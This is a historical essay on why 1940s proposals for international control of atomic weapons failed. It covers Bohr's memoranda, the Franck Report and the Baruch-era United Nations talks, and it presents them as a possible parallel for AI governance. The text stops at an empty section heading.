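# Why the atomic bomb did not unite nations as scientists expected, and what this implies for AI

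## The atomic bomb and the idea of international control

In the 1940s, scientists and diplomats used "international control of atomic energy" to mean placing atomic weapons, and the materials and plants needed to make them, under binding international rules or an international body. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr pressed the idea on Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, before anyone had built a bomb. It spread widely after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In June 1946 the American government proposed a version of it to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union responded with its own plan. The talks had failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

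Many supporters of international control expected the bomb's danger to bring the great powers together. Some people now expect the same of artificial intelligence. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the atomic negotiations partly with AI in mind. They suggest that radical cooperation becomes more feasible when a technology threatens everyone's existence, because the gains from agreement are so large. They also ask whether leaders would choose to cooperate.

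### Fissile material and the plants that make it

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split other nuclei. A material is fissile if it can sustain this chain reaction. Reactor operators hold the reaction steady and use the heat to make electricity, while a bomb releases the energy all at once. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, according to *Fissile Material Basics*, a primer from the American research institute IEER.

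Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are both hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so a plant has to separate the two by their very slight difference in mass, a process called enrichment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts weapon-grade uranium at more than 90 percent uranium-235. Plutonium-239 hardly occurs in nature, but it forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Since plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel, which is easier than enrichment. But the fuel is so radioactive that they need heavily shielded buildings and remote-handling equipment, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* notes. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that only eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first bomb,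 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Producing a few kilograms of bomb material required a mine and a very large factory, which gave the planners of the 1940s something they could try to control. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the US State Department, makes this point most fully. The consultants called uranium indispensable. Thorium, another heavy metal, could help to make explosive material, but only for someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. They wrote that protection would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron. Rich ores of uranium and thorium seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the area that anyone would have to watch. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous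 and used a huge amount of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, though they added that no law of nature guaranteed it, and they did not claim that an effort on this scale was impossible to hide.

The same physics also made any agreement difficult. A reactor that makes plutonium also makes heat, and an enrichment plant can supply power stations as well as bombs. Peaceful and military work were, in the consultants' words, "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A government that promised never to build a bomb could therefore still lawfully own nearly everything it needed for one, and its neighbours would have only its word that it would stop there. Few planners wanted to ban atomic energy outright, because they hoped for cheap electricity, new medicines and new tools for research, so they spoke of control rather than abolition.

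### The Agreed Declaration

On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman read reporters the Agreed Declaration he had signed with Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the prime ministers of Britain and Canada (Truman Library, 1945). In its first sentence, the three leaders stated that science had created "means of destruction hitherto unknown", that there could be no adequate military defence against them, and that no single nation could have a monopoly of them.

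The first premise needed little argument after Hiroshima. Barnard and colleagues found extensive expert testimony for the second and almost no dissent, with a reservation only about the remote future. They considered the third the most controversial. Some people argued that no other country could repeat the American work on its own, because it rested on so much accumulated knowledge and experience. Others doubted that any other country had the industry. Barnard and colleagues replied that competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science, that every country was already building this kind of industry to raise its standard of living, and that the incentive to catch up was overwhelming.

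Even the officials who supervised the consultants seriously questioned, in their covering letter of March 1946, whether any country besides Britain and Canada could produce atomic weapons within five years. Yet two of the five signatories, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised the Secretary of War in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came less than three and a half years after the letter, so the third premise came true sooner than many of the people acting on it expected.

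The argument from the three premises to international control works by elimination. If a country can neither block the weapon nor keep secret how to make it, it has to come to terms with the other countries that will have it. Barnard and colleagues made nearly the same argument, writing that neither countermeasures nor secrecy offered an adequate prospect of defence. But the premises do not rule out deterrence, since a country that cannot stop an attack may still deter one by threatening to retaliate. The consultants came close to considering this when they warned that a world in which atomic weapons were widespread would suit the United States badly, because Americans were reluctant to strike first and surprise would favour others. But they did not ask whether mutual fear of retaliation might keep an uneasy peace. Within months the American government was relying on its bomb to deter Soviet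 troops in Europe.

Truman, Attlee and King were more cautious than their opening sentence might suggest. They wrote that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee protection against a nation bent on aggression, and that only preventing war would give complete protection. They offered to share basic science with any country that would reciprocate, but withheld the details of industrial production until "effective enforceable safeguards" existed. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission that would work in stages, with each success building the confidence needed for the next stage. Putting safeguards before disclosure suited the country with the secrets, and the order of the stages became one of the main disputes of 1946.

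### The United Nations and the veto

The United Nations, the organisation they turned to, was three weeks old. Delegates from fifty nations had written its Charter in San Francisco between April and June 1945, before the first bomb test, and it does not mention atomic weapons. The UN's main body for war and peace, the Security Council, had eleven members. Six served two-year terms, and the other five (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) were permanent. Under Article 27 of the Charter, as it stood in 1945, any decision not about procedure needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could veto it.

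Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had agreed on the Security Council veto at Yalta in February 1945. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they did so because all three worried that the new organisation might otherwise force one of them into a war against its will. At San Francisco the smaller countries objected that the Security Council would be helpless whenever one of the great powers was itself the threat. The great powers insisted, and the smaller countries gave way because they wanted the organisation to exist. The United States and Britain had therefore wanted the veto too, though it mattered most to Moscow once atomic energy came up.

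In December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes took the proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side surprised Byrnes by accepting the proposal with one change, which made the commission answerable to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members were closer to Washington than to Moscow.

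The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution, by 47 votes to none. *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* sets out the commission's four tasks, almost word for word as they appear in the Agreed Declaration. The commission was to make proposals for exchanging basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, and creating safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". Every Security Council member had a seat, as did Canada.

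| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–August 1944 | Bohr urges Churchill and then Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about control |
| June 1945 | Delegates sign the United Nations Charter |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 15 November 1945 | Truman, Attlee and King issue the Agreed Declaration |
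| December 1945 | The Soviet Union agrees in Moscow to a UN commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
| March 1946 | American experts complete the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, under which an international body would own and run all dangerous atomic activities |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the official American plan, which adds punishment without a veto |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet plan, which would ban and destroy atomic bombs first |
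| December 1946 | The UNAEC backs the American plan by ten votes to none; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

The Baruch Plan had failed by early 1947, though diplomats kept up a token debate into 1948. Meanwhile, the total number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

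### Necessary and likely

Advocates of international control made two claims, often without distinguishing them. The first was that nations must control the bomb together if they want to be safe from atomic war. The second was a prediction that nations would agree to do so because the danger was so great. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, because a government in Moscow or Washington could believe that every large city was at risk and that joint control would be the best outcome for everybody, and still decide that having its own bomb was safer than trusting its rival's promise.

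The Agreed Declaration contains both claims. After the argument from the three premises, Truman, Attlee and King added that every nation, faced with these "terrible realities", would feel the need for the rule of law more urgently than before. They gave no evidence for this forecast. Barnard and colleagues wrote that anyone who doubted their plan would be acceptable should ask what the alternatives were; they had asked, and found no tolerable answer. This reply addresses only whether the plan was necessary, not whether Stalin or the US Senate was likely to accept it. However, they also wrote that they had not tried to settle how to win the agreement of other nations, which they left to the negotiators.

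David Lilienthal, who had chaired the five consultants, told an audience at Princeton in 1963 that they had followed a myth. "Our obsession with the Atom drove us to seek a Grand Solution", he said in the lecture, which opens Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*. Because the bomb was so colossal, they had believed that the response must be equally sweeping and that a radical change in human affairs was within reach.

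The record supports a weaker form of the prediction, that danger can widen the range of what governments will discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe find that fear of the bomb, coming straight after a terrible war, turned proposals that would normally have looked naive into serious policy. Only ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, then the one country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. The stronger prediction, that danger would lead governments to agree, failed in 1946. The failure of the talks does not settle the separate dispute over whether the world can be safe without international control.

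### The aviation precedent

Campaigners had made much the same argument about the aeroplane. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, notes that, in a less famous part of the speech, Baldwin spoke favourably, if not very hopefully, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. Holman traces the British enthusiasm for such schemes to the beliefs that international law could prevent war and that nobody could defend a city against bombers.

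Some schemes were detailed. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a disarmament expert, proposed that the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, should have its own air force of about a thousand fighters. It would cost at most £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. Aviation also had a dual-use problem. A country without an air force could still turn its airliners into bombers, so planners usually wanted to internationalise the airlines too. One British committee designed a corporation called World Airways that would own every aircraft and aerodrome on earth.

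France and Spain submitted plans for international control of aviation to the disarmament conference at Geneva in 1932 and 1933. When the British delegate Anthony Eden argued there for control of civil aviation, the American delegate replied that his country's geography made it neither feasible nor desirable, according to the press report *Regulation of Aviation* (Papers Past). By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join an international air force. The idea revived during the war and entered the United Nations Charter as Article 45, but no UN air force ever formed. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism* (2021), internationalists after August 1945 gave atomic energy the place that aviation had held in their campaigns. If that is right, the hopes of 1945 owed less to the bomb's special properties than those who shared them believed.

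In the older debate, J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, objected in 1928 that an international air force would have to follow a federation of Europe. He doubted that any nation would give the League the power to decide questions of war and peace, and cited two treaties of the 1920s that had failed.

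## Warnings before Hiroshima: Niels Bohr and the Franck Report

Spaight thought states would have to unite politically before they could share control of a weapon. Niels Bohr hoped for the reverse. He expected the atomic bomb to give the great powers a reason to confide in one another, and thought this confidence would then help them settle their other quarrels.

Early in 1943, while living in Copenhagen under German occupation, Bohr turned down a secret British invitation because he did not think anyone could build a bomb before the war ended, according to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006). That autumn he escaped to Sweden and then to England, where he learned how much progress the British and Americans had made toward a bomb. He joined the project as part of the British team and spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists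 were designing the bomb. From there he wrote to Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side, about how the bomb would affect relations between countries after the war.

### The memorandum of July 1944

Bohr put his case to Roosevelt in a memorandum dated 3 July 1944. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) contains long extracts from it and parts of a second memorandum from March 1945. Bohr's sentences are long and cautious, and several able people misread him, but his argument has a clear order.

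The American project was immense, yet Bohr noted that it had turned out far smaller than one might have expected, and that the work kept revealing easier ways to produce the explosive material and intensify its effects. Since the outline of the physics was common knowledge, he reasoned, other industrial countries would be able to build a bomb too, and each improvement would make it easier for them. Without an agreement, countries would compete and prepare in secret. A permanent threat to everyone, including the country that had once been ahead, might then outweigh any temporary advantage, "however great".

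To prevent a secret arms race, countries would have to exchange information and open their industry, including their military preparations, to one another. Bohr accepted that governments would hardly consider this without a guarantee of common security in return. Each would also doubt that the others were sincere. He thought that talks could resolve this doubt, because the partners could judge one another's sincerity only by asking what concessions each would make.

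Bohr therefore thought the side with the lead should speak first, and soon. In July 1944 he wrote that such an initiative should "uproot any cause of distrust" between the powers, and he suggested that scientists who had known each other before the war might make the first, non-committal contacts. In March 1945 he warned that if the Americans and British waited until they had gone much further, their approach might look like an attempt at coercion, and no great nation would give in to that. Early on, they would not have to disclose the project. They could ask what each partner would do if the possibilities that physicists already knew about came true.

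### Danger as a help to agreement

Bohr distinguished the claim that nations must agree from the forecast that they would. He told Roosevelt that the project would "not only seem to necessitate but should also" facilitate a new approach to international relations, and he had reasons for expecting it to make that approach easier.

Bohr thought nations could agree on atomic energy partly because the subject was new. They had long histories of dispute over borders and trade, but none over atomic energy, so they might approach it without prejudice. He also thought that the openness needed for security would do good in itself, since people who could learn freely about life in other countries would find it easier to respect them. Countries that joined an agreement would keep the industrial benefits of atomic energy. Fear would also encourage them to agree. Once the partners had had time to consider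 what refusal would mean, Bohr wrote, an understanding "could hardly fail to result".

That last prediction is the weakest part of Bohr's case, because a government that fears a cheating rival more than an arms race will see the danger as a reason to refuse. Bohr's answer was openness so complete that nobody could cheat unnoticed, but Moscow would find that concession the hardest to make. Bohr knew this, as Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, said in a 1964 lecture that Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr wanted to consult the Soviet government very early because he expected an open world to be so difficult for it.

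Atomic energy was so new in 1944 that nobody had fixed views about it. But its novelty also meant that no one knew what a monopoly of it was worth, and an official could easily imagine that it was worth a great deal.

Bohr's argument also has a circular problem, since countries would accept control only if they had confidence in one another, and that confidence depended on control. He hoped that a gesture from the stronger side would break the circle. A gesture can reassure a suspicious government only if a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to make it. Washington would have given up very little by asking a few hypothetical questions about the future of physics, so doing so would have proved little about its intentions. An offer to open the American plants would have proved much more, but Bohr did not say when, or whether, the United States should make that offer on its own.

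### Churchill, Roosevelt and Hyde Park

Bohr preferred to speak privately to people with the power to act. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, took Bohr's ideas to the President early in 1944 and encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss them. When Bohr reached London that spring, he found a letter from Pyotr Kapitza, a Soviet physicist and old colleague, inviting him to the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service suspected it was a veiled invitation to work on a Soviet bomb, and together they wrote a polite refusal.

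Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's vagueness and "inarticulate whisper" would keep Churchill from understanding him. Aaserud calls the interview a disaster. Churchill does not seem to have let Bohr explain himself fully, and talked about other matters with Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser.

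Bohr tried again six days later with a letter that helps explain why he did not persuade Churchill. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) compared modern physicists with alchemists, praised the harmony between British and American colleagues, and raised the question of control in one sentence, as something that "might perhaps influence the judgment of the statesmen". It did not mention the Soviet Union or say that Bohr wanted anyone to talk to Stalin.

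The meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August went much better. Roosevelt was warm and promised to raise the matter with Churchill, which left Bohr greatly encouraged. Then, on 18 or 19 September (the surviving copies disagree), Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home in New York State, and initialled a short aide-mémoire, a record of what they had agreed. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), which uses the British code name for the bomb project, they rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the project with a view to international control. They wrote that they might perhaps use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and that Britain and the United States should keep collaborating after the war. Finally, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly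 to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Oppenheimer thought this decision came from a substantial, perhaps total, misunderstanding. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak to Stalin in confidence, and had never wanted to tell the world. A memorandum written a few days after Hyde Park, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), supports Oppenheimer's reading. In it, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded a White House discussion at which Roosevelt worried about how much Bohr knew and whether he could be trusted. Bush had gathered that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by British and American control of the bomb. On the last point, Bohr had written nearly the opposite to Roosevelt in July.

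Churchill would probably have rejected Bohr's idea even if Bohr had explained it more clearly. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* traces Churchill's policy to 1943, when he was already warning of a "threat from the east" and hoping that an Anglo-American monopoly would keep the peace after the war. That plan gave him no reason to welcome early talks with Moscow. Roosevelt's position is harder to judge, because he told Bohr that he liked the idea but signed a rejection of it within a month.

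Others close to the project had independently reached much of Bohr's conclusion. Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would spoil relations with the Soviet Union. On 30 September 1944 he and James Conant proposed to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that all countries freely exchange scientific information under an international organisation, which would have unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military facility in the world. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

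Roosevelt did not show his advisers the aide-mémoire either. When he died in April 1945, Truman became President without knowing that the agreement existed. American officials had no authenticated text, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### The open letter of 1950, and what Bohr left unspecified

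After the war, Bohr at first made his case only in private. In 1948 he gave Secretary of State George Marshall a memorandum urging the United States to offer full openness to any country that would reciprocate. Marshall did not make the offer. Bohr went public on 9 June 1950, after the first Soviet test and about two weeks before the Korean War began, with a letter to the United Nations. In it he described his wartime efforts and called for "an open world".

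In 1944 Bohr had treated openness as part of an agreement on atomic energy. By 1948, after watching the United Nations talks fail, he had concluded that openness had to come before any such agreement. When organisers of the Stockholm appeal, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, sought his support in 1950, he objected strongly because he thought any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information.

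Bohr still wrote of "unique opportunities" and did not conclude that the danger had failed to bring nations together. He blamed the failed negotiations on a lack of confidence. That explanation fits the facts, but it would fit almost any failed negotiation, so the record of 1946 could hardly have counted against his original forecast. He also believed that a country which refused openness would be confessing that it had little faith in its own cause. But a country that is behind in weapons has a simpler reason to refuse, which is to keep its rival from learning how far behind it is or where its factories are.

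Bohr said little about who would reveal what, and in which order. He wanted talks to start before the bomb was ready, but he left the sequence after that to "the responsible statesmen". The order would have mattered to both Moscow and Washington. The Soviet Union would expose itself if it admitted inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Americans would have nothing left to bargain with if they handed over their knowledge first.

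Bohr went further on verification in March 1945, when he proposed a standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, to follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. He believed that the special effort needed to make the explosive material would make production easy to supervise, "provided only that the right of supervision is guaranteed". Obtaining that guarantee was the main difficulty. Bohr did not say who would choose the inspectors, or what the other countries would do if one of them refused to let inspectors into a factory.

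In July 1944 there were no atomic bombs yet, so Bohr had no need to say what should be done with them. He also did not ask the Americans to slow down, and he took care to say that his initiative would not interfere with the project's immediate military purpose. By 1950 two countries had the bomb, but his open letter does not propose what they should do with their stocks.

Oppenheimer defended this vagueness by arguing that Bohr wanted to act early enough to change the setting in which the problem would arise, and so change the problem itself. A detailed plan for two suspicious rivals would have missed his point. This account of Bohr's aim is fair, but it makes his proposal depend heavily on how Stalin would have responded, and Oppenheimer said he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope on that score".

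### The Franck Report and three false protections

By the spring of 1945 other scientists had begun to share these worries. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on producing fissile material, had mostly finished its job, and its scientists had time to think. Early in June the physicist Arthur Compton told his Chicago colleagues that the Interim Committee, a group of officials Stimson had appointed to advise on atomic policy, favoured using the bomb on Japan without warning. Seven scientists then formed a committee under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had been among the first to call for an American bomb, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who did most of the writing. They finished their report on 11 June.

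*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began with the question of whether the United States could protect itself without an agreement. It rejected secrecy, a monopoly of uranium, and a larger arsenal as ways to do so.

Secrecy might protect the United States for a few years at most, because other countries already had the knowledge. British scientists knew nearly everything except some engineering details, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. Once the war ended, the project's own staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems.

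A monopoly on uranium looked more promising, since Canada, Belgium and British India controlled the largest known deposits. But the Czechoslovak mines lay outside the Western group, and the Soviet Union was mining radium, which occurs with uranium, on its own territory. The Franck Report said the chance that a country covering a fifth of the world's land had no large deposits was too small to rely on. This directly challenged General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Groves had put great effort into buying up the world's ores and thought they mattered even more than secrecy to an American monopoly.

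The argument about numbers is the most interesting because it addresses deterrence, which the consultants of 1946 would pass over. Franck and his colleagues did not think the United States could build so many bombs that nobody would dare to attack it. American industry would produce "a larger number of bigger and better atomic bombs", but an enemy who feared being outgunned might be all the more tempted to strike first. He could hide bombs in every major American city and set them off together. The United States would have to retaliate by aircraft, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were widely spread out.

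The Franck Report estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive might destroy 500 square miles, and one could easily pick out a hundred American districts of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the country. The only other protection it saw was to break up the big cities and disperse industry across the continent. It admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and easier for a government with unlimited power over its people.

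### The forecast

The Franck Report warned that without an international agreement, the nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. It estimated that other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the Americans kept working hard.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The first estimate was only slightly too short, and much closer than Groves's estimate of twenty years. The test also showed that the Soviet Union had found enough uranium. It is less clear that Franck and colleagues were right about how other countries would catch up, because espionage helped the Soviet scientists, who might have needed longer without it. The second estimate was about whole arsenals, so a single test in 1949 is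 weak evidence for or against it.

The Franck Report underestimated the bomb. It predicted one equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the bombs dropped two months later had yields of about 15,000 and 21,000 tons, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). However, those bombs each weighed more than four tons, and the Chicago group was thinking of future bombs that would weigh less than one.

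### "Only lack of mutual trust"

The Franck Report was optimistic about the prospects for agreement, arguing that atomic war must horrify every nation. Britain and France, with their crowded cities, would be helpless. The Soviet Union might survive, because it had space and a government that could order people to move, but it too would dread the loss of Moscow and Leningrad. The report therefore concluded that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement", could stand in the way.

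This does not follow from what Franck and colleagues had just written about attack. If surprise is as powerful as they believed, and retaliation as weak, a country is safer with a monopoly than with a treaty, at least while the monopoly lasts. The Franck Report itself advised that if agreement looked unlikely, the United States should delay revealing the bomb and increase its lead, which would strengthen its position in a race "or in any later attempt at international agreement". Some officials in Washington wanted to keep the lead even while they negotiated. They did not want an agreement on equal terms, and greater trust would not have changed that.

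The two countries also faced unequal dangers. If the Soviet Union could survive an atomic war better than the United States, it had less to gain from preventing one. The Franck Report answered only that the Soviet Union would fear such a war too. That is true, but it does not show that the Soviet Union would give up as much as the United States to avoid one.

Sometimes two countries distrust each other because each has misjudged the other's intentions, and a generous act may correct the mistake. But if the side that strikes first wins, each has reason to be afraid even when it has judged the other's present intentions correctly, because those intentions may change and there may be no second chance. Part of the distrust would then come from the weapon. Franck and colleagues partly recognised this when they wrote that no paper agreement could be enough, since no nation could "stake its whole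 existence on trust" in another's signature. Their claim is more convincing if narrowed to say that countries would need far less trust if inspectors could catch a cheat in time. A lightly edited version of the text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), adds just after the sentence about trust that every party would have to be ready to sacrifice some of its sovereignty.

### The demonstration

Because they put so much weight on trust, Franck and colleagues cared a great deal about how the world would first learn of the bomb. They argued that if the United States used it on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that the American government sincerely wanted to abolish atomic weapons. They proposed setting off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but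 did not use." It might still bomb Japan afterward if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

Roosevelt had considered a similar idea nine months earlier. Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated 23 September, records that Roosevelt asked whether to use the bomb on the Japanese or only threaten them with it after a full-scale test in America. Bush replied that they could postpone the question, and Roosevelt agreed.

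The Franck Report recommended a demonstration only if leaders thought an agreement was possible. If they did not, Franck and his colleagues thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race. American scientists expected soon to produce fissile material from thorium and common uranium, which would give the country a substantial stock of bombs within five or six years. Franck and his colleagues thought it would be better to keep rivals guessing until then, though they recognized that secret work might itself make other nations suspicious. In either case, they opposed a surprise attack on Japan.

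Bohr's warning about coercion also applies to the demonstration. He had wanted to approach Moscow before the bomb was built, and a demonstration could only come afterward. Exploding the bomb in front of Soviet observers would have shown that the Americans were willing to spare a city, but also that they could destroy one whenever they chose. Nobody can know which of these Stalin would have given more weight.

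### Rationing ore or counting every pound

Franck and colleagues gave more detail than Bohr on how control might work, and proposed two methods, which countries could use separately or together.

The simpler option was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines and limit how much ore each country received, so that no country had enough to separate fissile material on a large scale. Inspectors would mainly have to watch the mines. The drawback was that rationing would also rule out nuclear power, although countries could still make radioactive materials for medicine, industry and research.

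The other method would let countries produce as much as they liked while inspectors kept exact accounts of "each pound of uranium mined". This would allow power stations, but inspectors would have to follow the material through every plant that handled it. Thorium would make the accounts harder to keep, because a country could use the same pound of fissile material repeatedly to make more from thorium. Large stocks would also build up legally, and a country that left the agreement could quickly turn them into bombs. The Franck Report mentioned a suggestion that countries dilute the material so that it could not be used in weapons until it was purified again.

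So the more peaceful use of atomic energy an agreement allowed, the more the inspectors would need to see, and the less warning they could give if a country broke away. Franck and colleagues wrote that the second method would need "more mutual trust and understanding". They introduced both methods with the words "Given mutual trust", although they had called the lack of that trust the only obstacle. They wrote that any attempt to hinder the inspectors should count as renouncing the agreement, but did not say what would happen next. Like Bohr, they did not say in what order the steps should be taken or what would happen to the bombs that the United States would already have.

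### How officials received the warnings

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, and he left the report with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Historians do not know whether Stimson ever saw it. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also argued that if the United States did not use the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

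Compton's second point used the scientists' own hope to argue against them. If danger was going to bring nations together, perhaps they had to see what the bomb did to a real city. Four days later Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer, who formed the Interim Committee's scientific panel, submitted *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). They reported that some colleagues expected military use to improve the international prospects. They said that they were closer to this view, and that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Hiroshima gave the world the warning that Compton wanted, but the great powers still did not reach an agreement. This counts against his hope, but it does not show that a demonstration would have worked better.

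The panel did take up part of Bohr's advice. It recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States should tell the Soviet Union, France and China about it and invite suggestions on how it could help peace. The Interim Committee accepted a version of this on 21 June, and at the same meeting confirmed that the bomb should be used on Japan without warning. Vaynman (2005) finds in *Nuclear Time Capsule* that neither the panel nor the committee seriously considered the Franck Report's discussion of international control.

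Officials had not ruled out international control. On 6 June, before the Chicago scientists had finished their report, Stimson had described to Truman an international committee with complete power to inspect. But he insisted that the United States disclose no secrets until control was in place, and he thought the country could build up enough fissile material to be safe if the Soviet Union refused. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable. The Interim Committee tentatively settled on keeping nuclear superiority while seeking political agreements with Moscow. Bohr had wanted the United States to approach Moscow before it gained superiority, because he thought superiority would spoil the attempt.

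At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman dropped even the invitation to talk. Stimson now doubted that any control body could work with a police state. On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin and mentioned, as casually as he could, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not call it an atomic bomb or suggest discussions about its future. Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the project, said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

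The Franck Report became public in May 1946, when the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it. Manhattan Project censors had first removed several passages that Wellerstein considers purely political. One was the warning that a surprise attack on Japan might "easily destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement. They blotted out another sentence so thoroughly that he could decipher it only in 2014, from an original copy, and he remains unsure of one word. It appears to express the fear that unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

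## The atomic scientists' public campaign, 1945–1947

Before Hiroshima, scientists who worried about the bomb could appeal only to officials, who mostly set their concerns aside. Afterwards, they could also appeal to the public. Within weeks they had formed associations at the main Manhattan Project laboratories, but the War Department asked them for "the greatest possible reserve", as Leo Szilard put it, and they kept quiet for two months. On 3 October 1945, Congress received a bill to govern atomic energy in the United States, and many of the younger scientists thought it would put their whole field under the Army. By the end of that month, delegates from the laboratories had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists (Drueding, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, 2004).

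Only six of the 23 delegates at the group's Washington office in November were 35 or older. Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, who had advised the Interim Committee, took no part. The first chairman, William Higinbotham of Los Alamos, soon opened membership to scientists who had never worked on the bomb, and the group became the Federation of American Scientists. *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia entry, puts its peak membership at about 3,000.

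Other groups did much of the work of informing the public. The Chicago scientists launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945 under Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report. Within a year it had a circulation of about 16,000. The National Committee on Atomic Information sent speakers and leaflets to churches, unions and the League of Women Voters. At one summer conference, 300 young Congregationalists re-enacted the Senate's hearings on atomic energy.

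The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired from May 1946, raised money for the campaign. Einstein began with a telegram asking several hundred prominent Americans for $200,000, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Time Line May 25, 1946*. "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking", he told them. The first appeal brought in nearly $100,000, and in November the committee set out to raise $1 million. Its tax status kept it from paying for lobbying, and the Federation, which did lobby, was $10,000 in debt by September 1946.

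### "One World or None"

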